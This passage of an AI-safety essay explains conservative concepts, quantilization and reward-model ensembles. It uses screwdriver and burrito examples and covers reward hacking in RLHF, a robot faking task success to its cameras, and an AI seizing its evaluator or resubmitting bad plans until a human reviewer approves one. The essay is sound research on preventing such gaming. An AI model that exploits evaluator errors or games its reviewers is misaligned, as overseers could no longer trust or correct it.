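Whether the machine then chooses a bad design depends on how it ranks the accepted ones. Suppose it considers 100,000 candidates, half of them unacceptable, and the boundary accepts 70% of the good half. About 35,000 good designs and 5 bad ones pass. If the machine chose among them at random, it would choose a bad one about once in 7,000 times. But if the bad designs are miniatures, they need less steel and are the cheapest. A machine that minimizes cost then chooses a bad design whenever at least one passes,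 which happens 99.3% of the time.

Real candidates are not independent, so 100,000 variations on one miniature may amount to only a few separate tries. But a search that can query the unfamiliarity score can move step by step from rejected designs toward accepted ones, and may find an error far sooner than random sampling. If the search is thorough enough, the outcome depends on whether the region contains any bad design that ranks above all the good ones.

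Selection also exaggerates the errors of a learned score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a search that draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If the errors average zero, have variance parameter v and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the winner's score overstates its true quality on average by at most

√(2v ln K)

For v = 1, the limit is 2.1 with 10 candidates, 3.7 with 1,000 and 5.3 with a million. The limit grows slowly, but these figures are for a score that is right on average for a random candidate. An unfamiliarity score has the same problem if a search picks the design that looks most familiar. The overstatement can be much larger if the errors have heavier tails.

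### Connecting the boundary to the optimizer

A builder can connect the boundary to the optimizer in several ways. Let U be the machine's own objective, such as money saved. Under a hard constraint, the machine picks the design with the highest U among those with u(x) ≤ t. Under a penalty, it maximizes U(x) − λu(x) with no cut-off. With sampling, it draws a design from the process that produced the accepted examples, without using U. With quantilization, it draws from the same process, but only from the share q of designs with the highest U.

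A hypothetical example shows how far each goes. Twelve independent measurements describe a screwdriver. Among accepted examples, each measurement follows a Gaussian, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score u is the squared distance from the average design. The saving depends only on the thinness of the shaft, one of the twelve measurements, and is v per standard deviation.

| Method | Thinness chosen, v = 1 | Thinness chosen, v = 4 |
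|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint that accepts 95% of insiders | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.25 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Sampling | Usually between −2 and 2 | Usually between −2 and 2 |
| Quantilization with q = 0.01 | Above 2.3, on average 2.7 | Above 2.3, on average 2.7 |

The hard constraint allows a squared distance of 21. An ordinary screwdriver's distance is spread over all twelve measurements, but the optimizer puts the full 21 into shaft thickness, because a thinner shaft saves money. The resulting shaft is 4.6 standard deviations thinner than average. Fewer than one accepted example in 400,000 would have a shaft that thin, even though the boundary looks reasonable on a test set. Lowering the threshold until it rejects 30% of insiders only reduces the deviation to 3.7.

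The penalty works better than the constraint when the saving is small but much worse when it is large, because a large enough saving can outweigh the penalty at any fixed λ. A builder can use both, so that the penalty keeps the design fairly ordinary when the saving is small and the constraint stops it at 4.6 however large the saving is.

Sampling is the only method in the table that doesn't optimize thinness, but it gives up any improvement over an ordinary screwdriver. It also needs a generator that reproduces the accepted process. If the generator works from a compressed description of each example, the compression can introduce errors. Taylor and colleagues warn that an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs, may treat weird objects as matches for the training data.

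### Quantilization and its cost bound

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under a base distribution, such as the way people usually act. A quantilizer keeps only the top share q and spreads all the probability over it, so it chooses any action with probability Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) ≥ 0 is the cost of an action, then

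Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

At q = 0.01, the expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If ordinary production makes one dangerous screwdriver in a million, the quantilizer makes at most one in 10,000. It reaches that rate only if all the dangerous ones are in the top 1%. The bound holds even if no one knows which screwdrivers are dangerous, or why.

A simpler procedure gives the same guarantee. If a machine draws 100 designs from the base distribution and keeps the best, each design is at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it is to be drawn once. A builder can also discard draws that the boundary rejects. If the boundary rejects 30% of draws, the remaining designs share all the probability, so the limit for a dangerous design that the boundary misses rises from 100 to about 143 times its chance of being drawn once. The boundary can still lower the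 total risk by removing the dangerous designs it detects.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out when the guarantee applies. The true performance of an action is U(a) + I(a), where I is a part of what people want that nobody wrote into U. The demonstrations must be good enough that the average of I over them is at least −k. If I is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least

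E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − k/q

and no other method can guarantee more for the same limit on how much likelier it makes any action.

A penalty gives no such guarantee, because the optimizer still chooses one fixed action. Suppose k is one unit of harm, and the accepted process makes a certain design one time in a million. That design could do a million units of harm without raising the process's average above one. With continuous measurements, each exact design has zero probability, so its hidden harm could be unlimited. The forum post *when to use quantilization* notes that this holds even for a penalty based on the logarithm of an action's probability. A hard constraint has the same problem, because it also produces one fixed design. Quantilization avoids this by choosing at random from many designs, so harm confined to any one of them adds little to the average.

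The guarantee weakens if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of all ordinary designs have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the rest have a hidden harm of 1,000. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look adequate, but the top 1% may come entirely from the harmful half. Carey proves that only plain imitation keeps a guarantee if hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large. If harm has a limit but benefit doesn't, either imitation or full optimization offers a better guarantee than quantilization.

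Quantilizing also gives weaker protection over repeated decisions, as MIRI acknowledges. If the machine quantilizes each step of a three-step plan at q = 0.01, it may make a particular sequence of steps up to a million times more likely. A builder should therefore quantilize whole plans or finished designs rather than each component.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the stated reward was misleading. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but was rewarded for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, players could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three, an ordinary optimizer got a high stated reward but low true performance, and the quantilizers did better.

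The results were weaker against plain imitation. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. A shortage of data may explain part of this. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations of hopping, 901 of the car and 380 of pinball, so the top 1% contained about 38, 9 and 4 examples. The top 1% of the screwdriver machine's 10,000 scans would contain 100.

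### The most likely burrito

In comments on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) questioned whether a builder needs a conservative boundary at all. He suggested keeping a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and making the object most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like object. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this might still lead to an extreme. If the accepted burritos are fresh and the rejected ones stale, the machine might remove every trace of staleness, or go further in whatever direction separates the two groups. It might also learn to model how people recognize burritos, then make a weird object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain it is a burrito.

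Suppose freshness is a number, with accepted burritos between 6 and 8 and rejected ones between 1 and 3. A classifier whose confidence rises with freshness scores 100 higher than 7. But suppose the machine assigns 90% probability to rules that set only a minimum and 10% to rules that also set a maximum of 8. It then gives a burrito at 7 a 100% chance of being real and one at 100 only a 90% chance, so Christiano's method would stay within the accepted range, as he hoped. If none of the rules sets a maximum, 7 and 100 tie, and another criterion, such as cost, decides between them.

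As with learning by agreement, the outcome therefore depends on whether at least one rule in the set excludes the extreme. Yudkowsky conceded that a rich enough set of hypotheses might produce conservatism automatically, but he thought it could be easier to engineer conservatism directly. Neither of them proposed sampling a typical burrito in this exchange. Sampling would avoid the push toward freshness, but it can replace the boundary only if the builder trusts the generator and is satisfied with an ordinary burrito.

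Three days later, Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In the first, the builder hopes that the AI will extend "burrito" to new cases as intended, an approach Christiano called hopeless. In the second, a burrito is whatever a real evaluation process would identify as one given enough time, and the AI only has to avoid mistakes. An AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then use it to earn a high reward, so nobody has to design conservative concepts separately.

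Yudkowsky asked where the evaluator would come from. It would have to detect poisons that its builders didn't know about, and the AI must not be able to seize control of it. Christiano thought the evaluator probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the AI making the burrito, though he wasn't certain. If it checks 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times the AI's resources on each one and increase total resource use by only half. He didn't think simply asking the evaluator to judge the burrito would be enough, and called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

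Random checks are better suited to training than to stopping a rare disaster. If 1% of burritos are checked, the first poisoned one has a 99% chance of going unchecked. The approach works only if earlier training has taught the AI not to make poisoned burritos. A boundary that tests every burrito would also test the first poisoned one, but it is far less capable than the evaluator Christiano had in mind.

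### Building the caution into the score

Another group of methods lowers the objective itself where data are sparse. Trabucco and colleagues did this for design problems in 2021 with conservative objective models, which learn from a fixed set of designs of known performance. Training includes a search for new designs that the model rates highly, and it lowers the model's predictions for those designs without lowering its predictions for the known designs. An optimizer that later follows the learned score then has less to gain by moving away from the known designs. The protection depends on the training search, since a stronger search may later find overrated designs that the training search missed.

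The same difficulty arises in offline reinforcement learning, because the agent learns how to act from a fixed record and cannot try new actions. Pessimistic versions often score an action by a lower confidence bound, μ − κσ, where μ is the estimated reward, σ is its uncertainty and κ is the degree of caution. With κ = 2, a familiar action with an estimated reward of 10 ± 1 scores 8, while an unfamiliar one estimated at 14 ± 5 scores 4.

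Researchers have tried similar rules on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and training then pushes a language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that, as this optimization continued, the reward model's score diverged from that of a stronger model standing in for human judgement. Coste and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with ensembles of reward models, combining their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The two more cautious rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, reduced how much the language model exploited errors in the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduced this exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because every member shared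 some errors. Ensembles helped more when their members already differed before reward training.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. It imagines an adversary who can shift probability toward the ensemble's low scores but pays for doing so:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

A small β penalizes the shift only lightly, so the result is cautious. In a made-up example, eight of ten reward models give a response 10 and two give it 0. The last column uses the paper's approximation for Gaussian scores, the mean minus σ²/(2β).

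| β | Exact formula | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.92 | 7.91 |
| 10 | 7.05 | 7.11 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 1.61 | −0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −80.9 |

As β increases, the exact formula moves from the mean, 8, to the minimum, 0. At β = 1 the approximation is already below every individual score. The exact formula is useful for a conservative concept because, at β = 1, two zeros keep the result at about 1.61 even if the other eight scores are each a million, while the mean would rise to 800,000. Hahami and colleagues also show that a standard Bayesian treatment, with no adversary, raises the reward of uncertain responses, so averaging over uncertainty is not enough to make an optimizer cautious.

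Other recent work applies the same idea in different ways. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward in an ensemble for a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) accounts for reward uncertainty when optimizing the language model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which an earlier section described as a detector, to penalize responses whose features are far from those typical of the model before reinforcement learning.

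### How much the ensembles help

Afrin and Shihab measured how much such rules help under search. Their theory starts with J evaluators whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their mean score has variance

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Four independent evaluators would reduce the variance to a quarter, but four real ones reduced it only as much as about 1.5 independent evaluators would. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors if the errors are equally large. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of evaluators would reduce the variance no more than 1.8 independent ones would.

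Disagreement between evaluators doesn't reveal the errors they share. Suppose every evaluator overrates tiny screwdrivers by 5 points. The scores would be the same if tiny screwdrivers really were 5 points better and nobody had made an error. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. The builder needs outside evidence, such as a torque test.

They tested this on school mathematics problems, where a small language model wrote 32 answers to each and an ensemble of evaluators picked one. On 120 test problems, five evaluators together chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators on average, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. The ensemble also overestimated the quality of its chosen answers less. But none of the more elaborate rules, including the minimum and the uncertainty penalty, reliably chose correct answers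 more often than the plain mean. The largest improvement was 0.8 points, or one problem in 120.

The test was difficult for all the methods because the small model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt. It also covered only one task and at most 32 candidates, so a cautious rule might do better under a longer search. An attempt to certify a limit on the overstatement gave no useful bound because, with 80 pairs of answers for certification, the allowance for sampling error was far larger than the variance it was meant to bound. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful certificate would take about 100,000 pairs.

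### Whether the builder still has to foresee loopholes

The hope expressed on Arbital that a conservative planner would exclude dangers nobody thought of is most realistic for plans that need strange steps. Suppose a loophole in a rule against large side effects lets an AI plan to turn all the matter within reach into pink-painted cars. The plan includes taking stars apart for material. No approved plan contains anything like this step, so a conservative planner would reject the plan even if nobody had noticed the loophole.

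Familiar steps can be harmful too. In Arbital's article, a conservative planner asked to produce smiles might limit itself to existing causes of smiles, such as heroin. Heroin would have a low unfamiliarity score if any of the examples involved it. To exclude it, someone has to foresee the problem and either leave such cases out of the examples or name them in the specification.

A design can also be dangerous when each of its parts is familiar. Suppose the boundary checks each of the twelve measurements separately and accepts any value above the lowest 1%. An optimizer could choose the lowest accepted value for all twelve, including the thinnest shaft, the softest steel and the lightest handle that pass. If the measurements are independent, ordinary production would combine twelve values this low only once in 10<sup>24</sup> screwdrivers. A boundary on the total squared distance rejects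 this design, which has a distance of 65 against a limit of 21, but still accepts the single very thin shaft from the earlier example.

Other plans keep the observations ordinary but change what causes them. Researchers trained a robot to put a block in a slot and to recognize success from its camera images. The robot instead held the block where it only appeared to the cameras to be in the slot. Giving the system the positions of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem. A boundary around camera images would have accepted the misleading images. Conservative planning offers some protection because it also checks whether the steps resemble approved ones. In Arbital's example, an AI has to move a box across a room in a game. If the human players it watched all walked, it should walk too, even if it could fly.

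With conservatism, a builder no longer needs to foresee each strange plan, but still has to choose the right features, as with the toxin, and combine them in a way that detects unusual combinations.

### Useful novelty and human review

The same boundary will reject improvements. It would exclude a new alloy that makes a safer screwdriver, or a new way to cook a burrito, even one with fewer side effects than any familiar way. Arbital suggests that the AI could keep such a plan, flag the unfamiliar step and show it to a person before acting. If the AI were instead asked for plans with few unfamiliar steps, it would discard the new method without anyone seeing it.

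The reviewer has to check a flagged step before the machine takes it, and needs the reason for the flag as well as the finished plan. For the alloy, the machine might report that 4% of the metal is an element absent from every accepted example, and the builder could then order a toxicity test.

The machine can also search for the reviewer's errors. If a person wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000, and the machine can submit different bad plans until one is approved, the chance of an approval passes 50% after about 700 submissions. The system should therefore limit resubmissions and show the reviewer the earlier rejections. It should also choose what to submit without using a model of what the reviewer tends to approve. The detector has to flag few enough cases for the reviewer to check them carefully.

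A system that flags only unfamiliar steps will miss accepted designs that a search has selected for some rare property. Arbital proposes treating a design as exceptional if it is the only familiar one with the property that the optimizer wants. A builder can approximate this by adding the objective, such as production cost, to the measurements. If accepted screwdrivers cost between 80 cents and two dollars to make and the winning design costs 9 cents, a person should find out why before the machine makes it. The idea is hard to state in general because every planned event is unusual at least in that the AI planned it.
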